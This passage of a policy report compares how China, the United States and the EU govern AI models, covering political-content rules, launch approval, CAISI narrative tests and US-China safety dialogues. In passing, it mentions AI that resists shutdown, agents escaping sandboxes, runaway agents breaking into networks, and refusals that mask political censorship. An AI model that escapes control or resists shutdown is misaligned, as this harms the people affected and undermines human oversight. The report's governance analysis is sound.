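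Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving the capability decision to a separate technical body that applied published criteria and had no authority over content. They could also require monitoring methods that protect privacy. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Clio system as evidence that companies can monitor queries this way. The CAC seems unlikely to accept either limit, since both would reduce its control over information. The proposal's safety benefits might still be worth having, but people who value free expression would have good reason to support it for a few very capable models and oppose it for the rest.

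### What launch approval would take in the West

Western governments would have to acquire the power that the CAC already has. The American government came close to using such a power in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. The controls barred foreign nationals from access, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. According to Hogue-Spears, a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted".

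During those weeks officials could delay a model, but companies had no published standard for getting it released. China's content standard at least lists the questions a company has to prepare for. To turn the American episode into a regular procedure, Congress would have to choose an agency, define which models need approval, set deadlines and create a right of appeal. American courts would probably accept such a law more readily if it dealt only with capabilities. The government would already have some testers at CAISI, which evaluates models but has published little on biological uplift.

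Europe would need a smaller legal change. The Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict it once it is on the market. Legislators could amend the AI Act so that a model with systemic risk needed the Commission's approval before release, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the small AI Office would face the same shortage of experts as the CAC. American developers could also launch in Europe last, or not at all, leaving European regulators with a veto over models already in use elsewhere.

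## Political-content requirements in the United States and Europe

Western governments have also begun to address the political content of chatbots' answers. The US federal government does this mainly by setting terms for the models it buys. The European Union relies on its rules for large online platforms and very capable models. Neither requires a chatbot to pass a political test before the public can use it.

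### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Federal agencies may buy only large language models developed in line with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
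- Ideological neutrality: a model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not deliberately build ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump could cite some real failures, such as an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. But the order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts.

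Suppose a government researcher asks a model why two racial groups own homes at different rates. A good answer would probably mention past discrimination in lending, along with income and family wealth. One official could praise this answer as accurate while another objects that it relies on the idea of systemic racism, and the order doesn't settle which of them is right.

### What vendors supply and what a breach costs

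On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to apply the order. It repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI", which makes the neutrality principle look more even-handed. The memorandum covers any large language model that an agency buys, except for national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

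Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of the vendor's bias tests. OMB suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask for one speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it, then check whether the two are equally thorough.

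An agency can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A Chinese company that retrained its chatbot to pass the content test would have to disclose this, and an American company that adjusted its model for Europe might have to as well.

OMB sets no pass mark and supplies no questions. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair if the aim is to detect bias, since a vendor can choose a test its model does well on. But an official bank of political questions with approved answers would be much closer to the Chinese system, so the loose requirements also protect vendors from political control.

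If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. OMB also tells agencies to treat the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* warns that this could expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages and a penalty for each false invoice. A vendor that fraudulently billed $4 million might owe $12 million plus penalties. However, the government would have to prove that the vendor at least recklessly disregarded the truth, and an agency's dislike of some of the model's answers would not be enough.

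### How the terms softened in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, published a much stricter draft clause in March 2026. Contractors would have had to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles", and the government could have run automated tests and suspended models that failed, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government*. The draft would also have prohibited models from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. China's content test does almost the opposite and requires models to refuse certain questions. Read literally, the American draft might also have overridden some refusals developers had added for safety.

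The draft came out during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reports that Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and that GSA ended a government-wide agreement with the company. The dispute showed other vendors how quickly they could lose federal business, although it wasn't about political bias.

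GSA revised the clause in June. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the new draft, and that the unbiased-AI requirements were one source of objections. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops those requirements, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

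The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. A vendor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. If the government ends a contract for cause, the removal costs charged to the vendor can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agencies their chatbots for $1, so the cap on such an order would be 25 cents. Losing access and reputation would matter far more to such a vendor than the bill.

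In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, because the executive order remains in force. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors whose content they disliked.

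The clause covers AI that the government buys, but generally not tools that contractors use only internally. It temporarily departs from GSA's ordinary rules, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract because a model gave politically biased answers.

### States, the trade commission and Congress

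In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might violate the state's consumer-protection law. The inquiry appears not to have led to a lawsuit, and one would have been hard to win, because a ranking like this is mostly opinion.

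In December 2025 Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. He had in mind laws like one that Colorado has since replaced, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it changes an accurate answer to satisfy such a law.

This makes some sense for a chatbot that misreports crime statistics but less for a hiring tool, because a score that ranks applicants is a recommendation and can be corrected for bias without becoming false. The commission's July 2026 statement on state AI laws is only a proposal.

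In March 2025, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked AI companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their models. Congress appears to have passed no law on political bias in models since then.

### A federal test of Chinese narratives

The US government also tests the political content of foreign models. Trump's AI Action Plan called for evaluating how closely Chinese models align with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. CAISI, the federal centre which tested DeepSeek's models for jailbreaks, published its first results in September 2025.

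CAISI asked models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. A model's score is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, the model scores 20 percent on that question.

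NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The absolute numbers were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's CAISI ran the models' weights on its own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference.

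CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later with a larger set of questions. The model scored about 26 percent for compliance with the party in Chinese and 7 percent in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. These scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3.1's earlier ones because the questions changed.

Taken literally, the scoring would reward a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, since a refusal repeats no talking points. It also counts only one government's narratives, so a model that repeated every claim of the US State Department could get a perfect score.

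A company does not need a good score to release a model in the United States. CAISI tested both models after they were available, and its results impose no legal duty on their developers. The results could still affect sales because, according to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with GSA to help evaluate AI for USAi, a government platform that gives agencies access to AI models.

CAISI's later reports have concentrated on other subjects. NIST's findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro include no narrative scores. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) focuses on general ability, cyber skills, agent security and safeguards against misuse. CAISI may still run the narrative test without publishing the results.

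### Measuring slant without an answer key

CAISI had to decide in advance which narratives were false or misleading. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that does not require this judgment. Researchers ask a target model and several baseline models the same questions, then measure how far the target's answers deviate from the others. A large deviation suggests that the target's developer has steered it on that subject.

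The researchers wrote 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and collected 800 answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers deviated significantly from the baselines, but those from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, neither version deviated significantly. DeepSeek's unusual answers therefore seem specific to topics sensitive in China.

The method's main weakness is that it only measures how far a model's answers differ from those of the baseline models. Most of the baselines came from Western developers, and the researchers acknowledge that Chinese baselines could give different results. If all the baselines shared a slant, a more accurate model would appear biased. A close match on American politics could mean that every model was balanced, or that they had all learned the same bias from similar training data. An agency could use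 this method to find answers worth a closer look, but not to prove that a vendor had broken the neutrality principle.

### Manipulation and elections in Europe

In the EU's Code of Practice, harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people making high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The drafters were especially concerned about long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence.

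The Western test depends on what a model can do to people's judgment, whereas the Chinese test depends largely on whether an answer is acceptable to the state. A political campaign that used a model to pose as voters' neighbours in a million private conversations would raise concern under the Western test whichever party it supported, but a model telling one user that a politician had lied would not.

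A regulator could easily confuse political censorship with resistance to manipulation when measuring results. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models respond to requests that could serve influence campaigns, found that Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. It also tested 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests about benign claims but only 18 percent of those about China, while Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 percent of the benign requests and 83 percent of those about China. Part of DeepSeek's apparent resistance to manipulation was therefore political censorship, and a European evaluator who counted only refusals would give the company credit for it.

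The AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. But the EU's main tool for elections is the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and civic discourse, reduce serious risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. They must also assess any new feature that could critically affect these risks before launching it, but they don't need the Commission's approval to launch.

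The act can apply to a chatbot inside a large search engine or to one that the Commission designates separately, as it did with ChatGPT. In May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over information about the risks of Bing's generative features. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that such services warn users about errors and direct them to official sources. These rules are best suited to problems like a chatbot telling thousands of people the wrong voting deadline.

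Under the Digital Services Act, other European and national laws determine what content is illegal, and these vary considerably. The Act itself doesn't make false political statements illegal, and companies choose how to deal with lawful but misleading content. Critics say that a company facing a large fine will remove lawful opinions to be safe. This objection is serious because "civic discourse" is a vague term and a cautious company may prefer its chatbot to avoid politics.

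### Comparison with China

| Question | China | US federal purchasing | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable content? | The state, through regulations and the standard used in filing | The president and agencies, in broad terms; vendors design most tests | Legislators define illegal content and the risks; companies choose most safeguards |
| What does the duty cover? | Public services that could shape opinion | Models that federal agencies buy | The largest platforms and search engines, and models with systemic risk |
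| Can officials block a launch? | Yes | No, but an agency can refuse to buy a model or stop using it | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict a model later |
| Can a court review the decision? | In principle, though a successful challenge is unlikely | Yes, through contract and constitutional claims | Yes, in the EU courts |

The U.S. executive order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a vendor couldn't sue just because an agency had bought a biased model from a rival. But the vendor could challenge the termination of its own contract, or argue that the government had violated the First Amendment. In China, a company can sue agencies over many administrative decisions, but only in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

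#### Why the resemblance might be real

Both governments have officials judge the politics of a chatbot's answers, using terms that officials can interpret broadly. "Unsolicited ideological content" is hardly clearer than "harm to the national image". A company that can't tell which answers break the rules will avoid any that might, particularly if the same administration has recently cut off one of its competitors.

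The pressure can also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Developers usually train one base model for all their customers because training a second one is expensive. If a developer changed that model's training to please federal buyers, a student who asked the public version about racism would get the altered answers too. The developer might make this change quietly, before any agency complained, leaving no agency decision for a court to review.

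#### Why it might be superficial

Like any customer, the government can refuse to buy a product it considers biased, and it has a reasonable interest in accurate tools for its staff. A company can ignore Trump's order, lose its federal contracts and still offer Americans a chatbot that mocks the president, whereas no Chinese company could legally offer the mainland public one that mocks China's leader. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

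A vendor that wants federal business may not have to change its public model. It can give the government version different standing instructions, which cost far less than new training. OMB's memorandum mentions such customisable instructions.

American free-speech law supports this separation. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't require groups to adopt its opposition to prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS. By similar reasoning, an agency could probably demand neutral answers for its own employees but couldn't require the vendor to change what it offers everyone else. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, the Court also rejected the idea that a state may correct the ideological balance of private speech. Courts haven't settled how far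 either case protects a chatbot's answers.

The argument that the resemblance is superficial is stronger on legal power than on informal pressure. GSA retreated from the March draft after companies and civil-liberties groups objected publicly, which supports the argument. But informal pressure requires no legal power over the public version. Researchers could test whether that pressure works by asking a vendor's government and public versions the same political questions before and after the vendor wins a federal contract. If both versions moved in the direction the administration favours, the purchasing rules would be affecting what the public reads, even though no official had ordered the change.

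## Evidence for and against convergence

So far, China and the West have converged most on the risks they name and much less on what they require of companies. Chinese officials now write about AI escaping human control, and American officials test chatbots for political slant. But governments can name the same risks and still test for different things, or run the same tests without making companies act on the results. Their officials can also meet regularly while their laws stay far apart.

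### What Chinese and American documents shared in 2024

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. In April 2024 the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly government policies and company papers. They read each one line by line in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the AI risk or governance method discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "weak" overlap meant that most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

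| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; discrimination; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
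| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. Even policies with a "moderate" grade can differ greatly. Licensing and registration got that grade because both governments kept track of some models. But Biden's 2023 order required developers to notify the government about very large training runs, while China's filing requirement covered services that could sway the public.

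The American half of the study is dated. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order that Trump revoked in 2025. The study also leaves out state laws, which now contain the main American duties for frontier developers. On the Chinese side, GB/T 45654-2025 and all three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework appeared after the analysis was finished.

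Siddiqui and colleagues found that loss of control was discussed far more in the United States than in China. If someone repeated the study today, they would probably find more Chinese concern about it. They might also find less overlap on how to govern AI if they again used only national documents, because Washington has dropped much of what Biden required. Including US state laws could change that result.

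### The risks each side names

Some of the agreement on catastrophic risk predates the laws. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of misuse and "unintended issues of control". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a stronger warning, of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from both countries. The scientists weren't speaking for their governments, but version 3.0 of China's framework now officially addresses many of the same concerns.

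The two governments therefore seem to resemble their countries' experts, who, according to Concordia AI's Brian Tse, largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The events of 14 September 2026 illustrate this well.

That day, *China Daily* published its "coordinated play" editorial, which compared the slowdown plan of Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, CNA reports. The *Global Times*, another state newspaper, had called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" the day before, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". Yet TC260 released version 3.0, with its warnings about AI that resists shutdown, on the same day as the editorial. A day later Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China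 Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

These statements conflict less than they seem to. *China Daily* objected mainly to Americans writing the rules without China, and that objection would hold even if the danger were real. The *Global Times* went further and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The editorials strongly suggest that Beijing would reject limits designed by American companies, but they give little reason to think it dismisses the risk.

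President Trump was more dismissive, describing the warnings about AI as a "global warming scam", also on 14 September, according to ETV Bharat. For a few days at least, Beijing's official language was closer to the extinction framing than Trump's. Governments can also diverge again in the risks they name, and in the United States those risks may depend heavily on who is president.

### The tests each side runs

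Siddiqui and colleagues found that China and the United States both wanted models tested before and after launch, but for different things. CAICT, the government-affiliated institute, included hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark but filed them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography, and only later renamed the category. The American documents focused instead on how much help a model would add to what was already on the internet.

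Chinese testers have since borrowed some Western methods. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two biology benchmarks from American research groups. CAICT's 2025 report on code-writing models refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, Britain and major developers, according to Zhang and colleagues. Methods like these spread without agreement between governments because their authors publish them. But none of the borrowed tests is known to determine whether a Chinese chatbot can launch.

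The US and China may soon try to share testing methods directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release. The two sides could fairly safely compare how many attempts to give a model, which tools to allow and how to grade the results. They would be much warier of sharing the questions and scores, because good questions about pathogens show what experts consider dangerous, and the scores would show a rival what each country's models can do.

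### The duties each side imposes

Zhang and colleagues see an "emerging global convergence" around frontier safety policies. That describes Europe and the three American states well, since all now expect developers to write such plans. It describes China less well, because Chinese companies' plans and pledges are voluntary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that current Chinese measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms". So far, convergence in China is mostly something they hope to bring about.

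A sceptic could argue that official Chinese writing about catastrophe doesn't guide regulation at all. On this view, the writing takes little effort, impresses foreign audiences and supports China's claim to a leading role in global AI governance. The sceptic could point to a filing process that still concentrates on content, and to a draft compute threshold that would apply only to exports.

Regulation often comes years after the first official warnings, which is the best reply to the sceptic. The planned mandatory standard for AI agents will be a good test of that reply. If the final text requires developers to test whether an agent can escape its sandbox, the sceptic will have been wrong about at least one catastrophic risk. If it covers only data leaks and user permissions, it would support the sceptic's view. Until the standard appears, the sceptic has the better case on binding duties,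 but not on what Chinese officials believe.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Siddiqui and colleagues recount that American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva under President Biden and agreed to keep it from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. The present dialogue began within economic and trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of them.

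After meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents (Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, 2026). Bessent wanted protocols for dangers such as runaway agents and non-state actors. Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing kept the term "AI" but said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

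#### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a much more general aim. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance.

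The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. Both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have published an outcome, and it is unclear whether the round took place.

#### What an incident channel would need

The case for a US-China channel is strong. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack, and Washington would have no established way to assure them that it wasn't. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche making a similar argument. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks how the text will define an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line.

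Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Neither country has a suitable national system yet, since the American reporting duties are in state laws and China's emergency guidelines are voluntary. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, the US government might first learn of it from the Chinese government.

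This gap could lead the two countries to adopt more similar duties. A shared notification threshold would be of little use unless companies in both countries had to report incidents that met it. The channel may therefore contribute more to convergence than the general dialogue, which can continue for years without either country changing a law.

### Pressures that need no agreement

Developers who sell in several markets must follow the rules of each. A Chinese company that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe must evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, even if the Chinese government doesn't require it. Once the company has paid for those tests, it has less reason to oppose a similar rule at home. It could also avoid the cost by staying out of Europe, so the pressure toward convergence depends on how much the company wants European customers.

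Shared incidents probably produce convergence faster than treaties do. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and by late September, without a treaty, Chinese regulators had warned about similar escapes and Bessent wanted to discuss runaway agents with Beijing.

China and the West could still respond differently to the same incident. According to Now Finance, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said AI laboratories could slow their work whenever they liked. His argument supports holding companies responsible, which could lead to lawsuits as easily as to a safety standard.

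### Chips, blocs and suspicion

The contest over computing power is the strongest pressure against convergence. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for data centres outside China that rent out American chips to Chinese companies, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated in October that American chips would provide about 65 percent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, with nearly half of that rented abroad. The new rule could therefore threaten nearly a third of China's expected total.

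These controls also make openness riskier for Chinese companies. A public report on a new model's training and abilities could help American officials work out which chips the company had used and whether the controls were failing. This gives Chinese regulators a good reason not to copy California's disclosure rules, even if they admire them.

Amodei wants the industry to slow down for safety's sake, but he has also urged Congress to ban exports of the most advanced chips to China, HK01 reports. This makes Chinese suspicion of the slowdown proposals easier to understand. Amodei may sincerely believe both measures reduce risk, but a Chinese official who sees them together could reasonably conclude that China is supposed to slow down more.

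The United States and China are also building separate groups of partners. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles", according to 經濟通's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Australia signed the declaration and within days agreed to an AI dialogue with China on safety, governance and applications, according to United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* (2026). Smaller countries may be able to talk to both sides, but the declaration treats sensitive AI technology as something to keep from rivals.

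Few of the people closest to the talks expect much more. Bessent said the two countries' approaches "will not always converge". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to as much as the relationship allows, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

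Siddiqui and colleagues cite a more hopeful precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations, although each still saw the other as its main enemy. It is encouraging for an incident channel, because China and the United States both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It is much less relevant to domestic AI rules, since Washington and Moscow could cooperate on accidents without agreeing on what their citizens were allowed to read.
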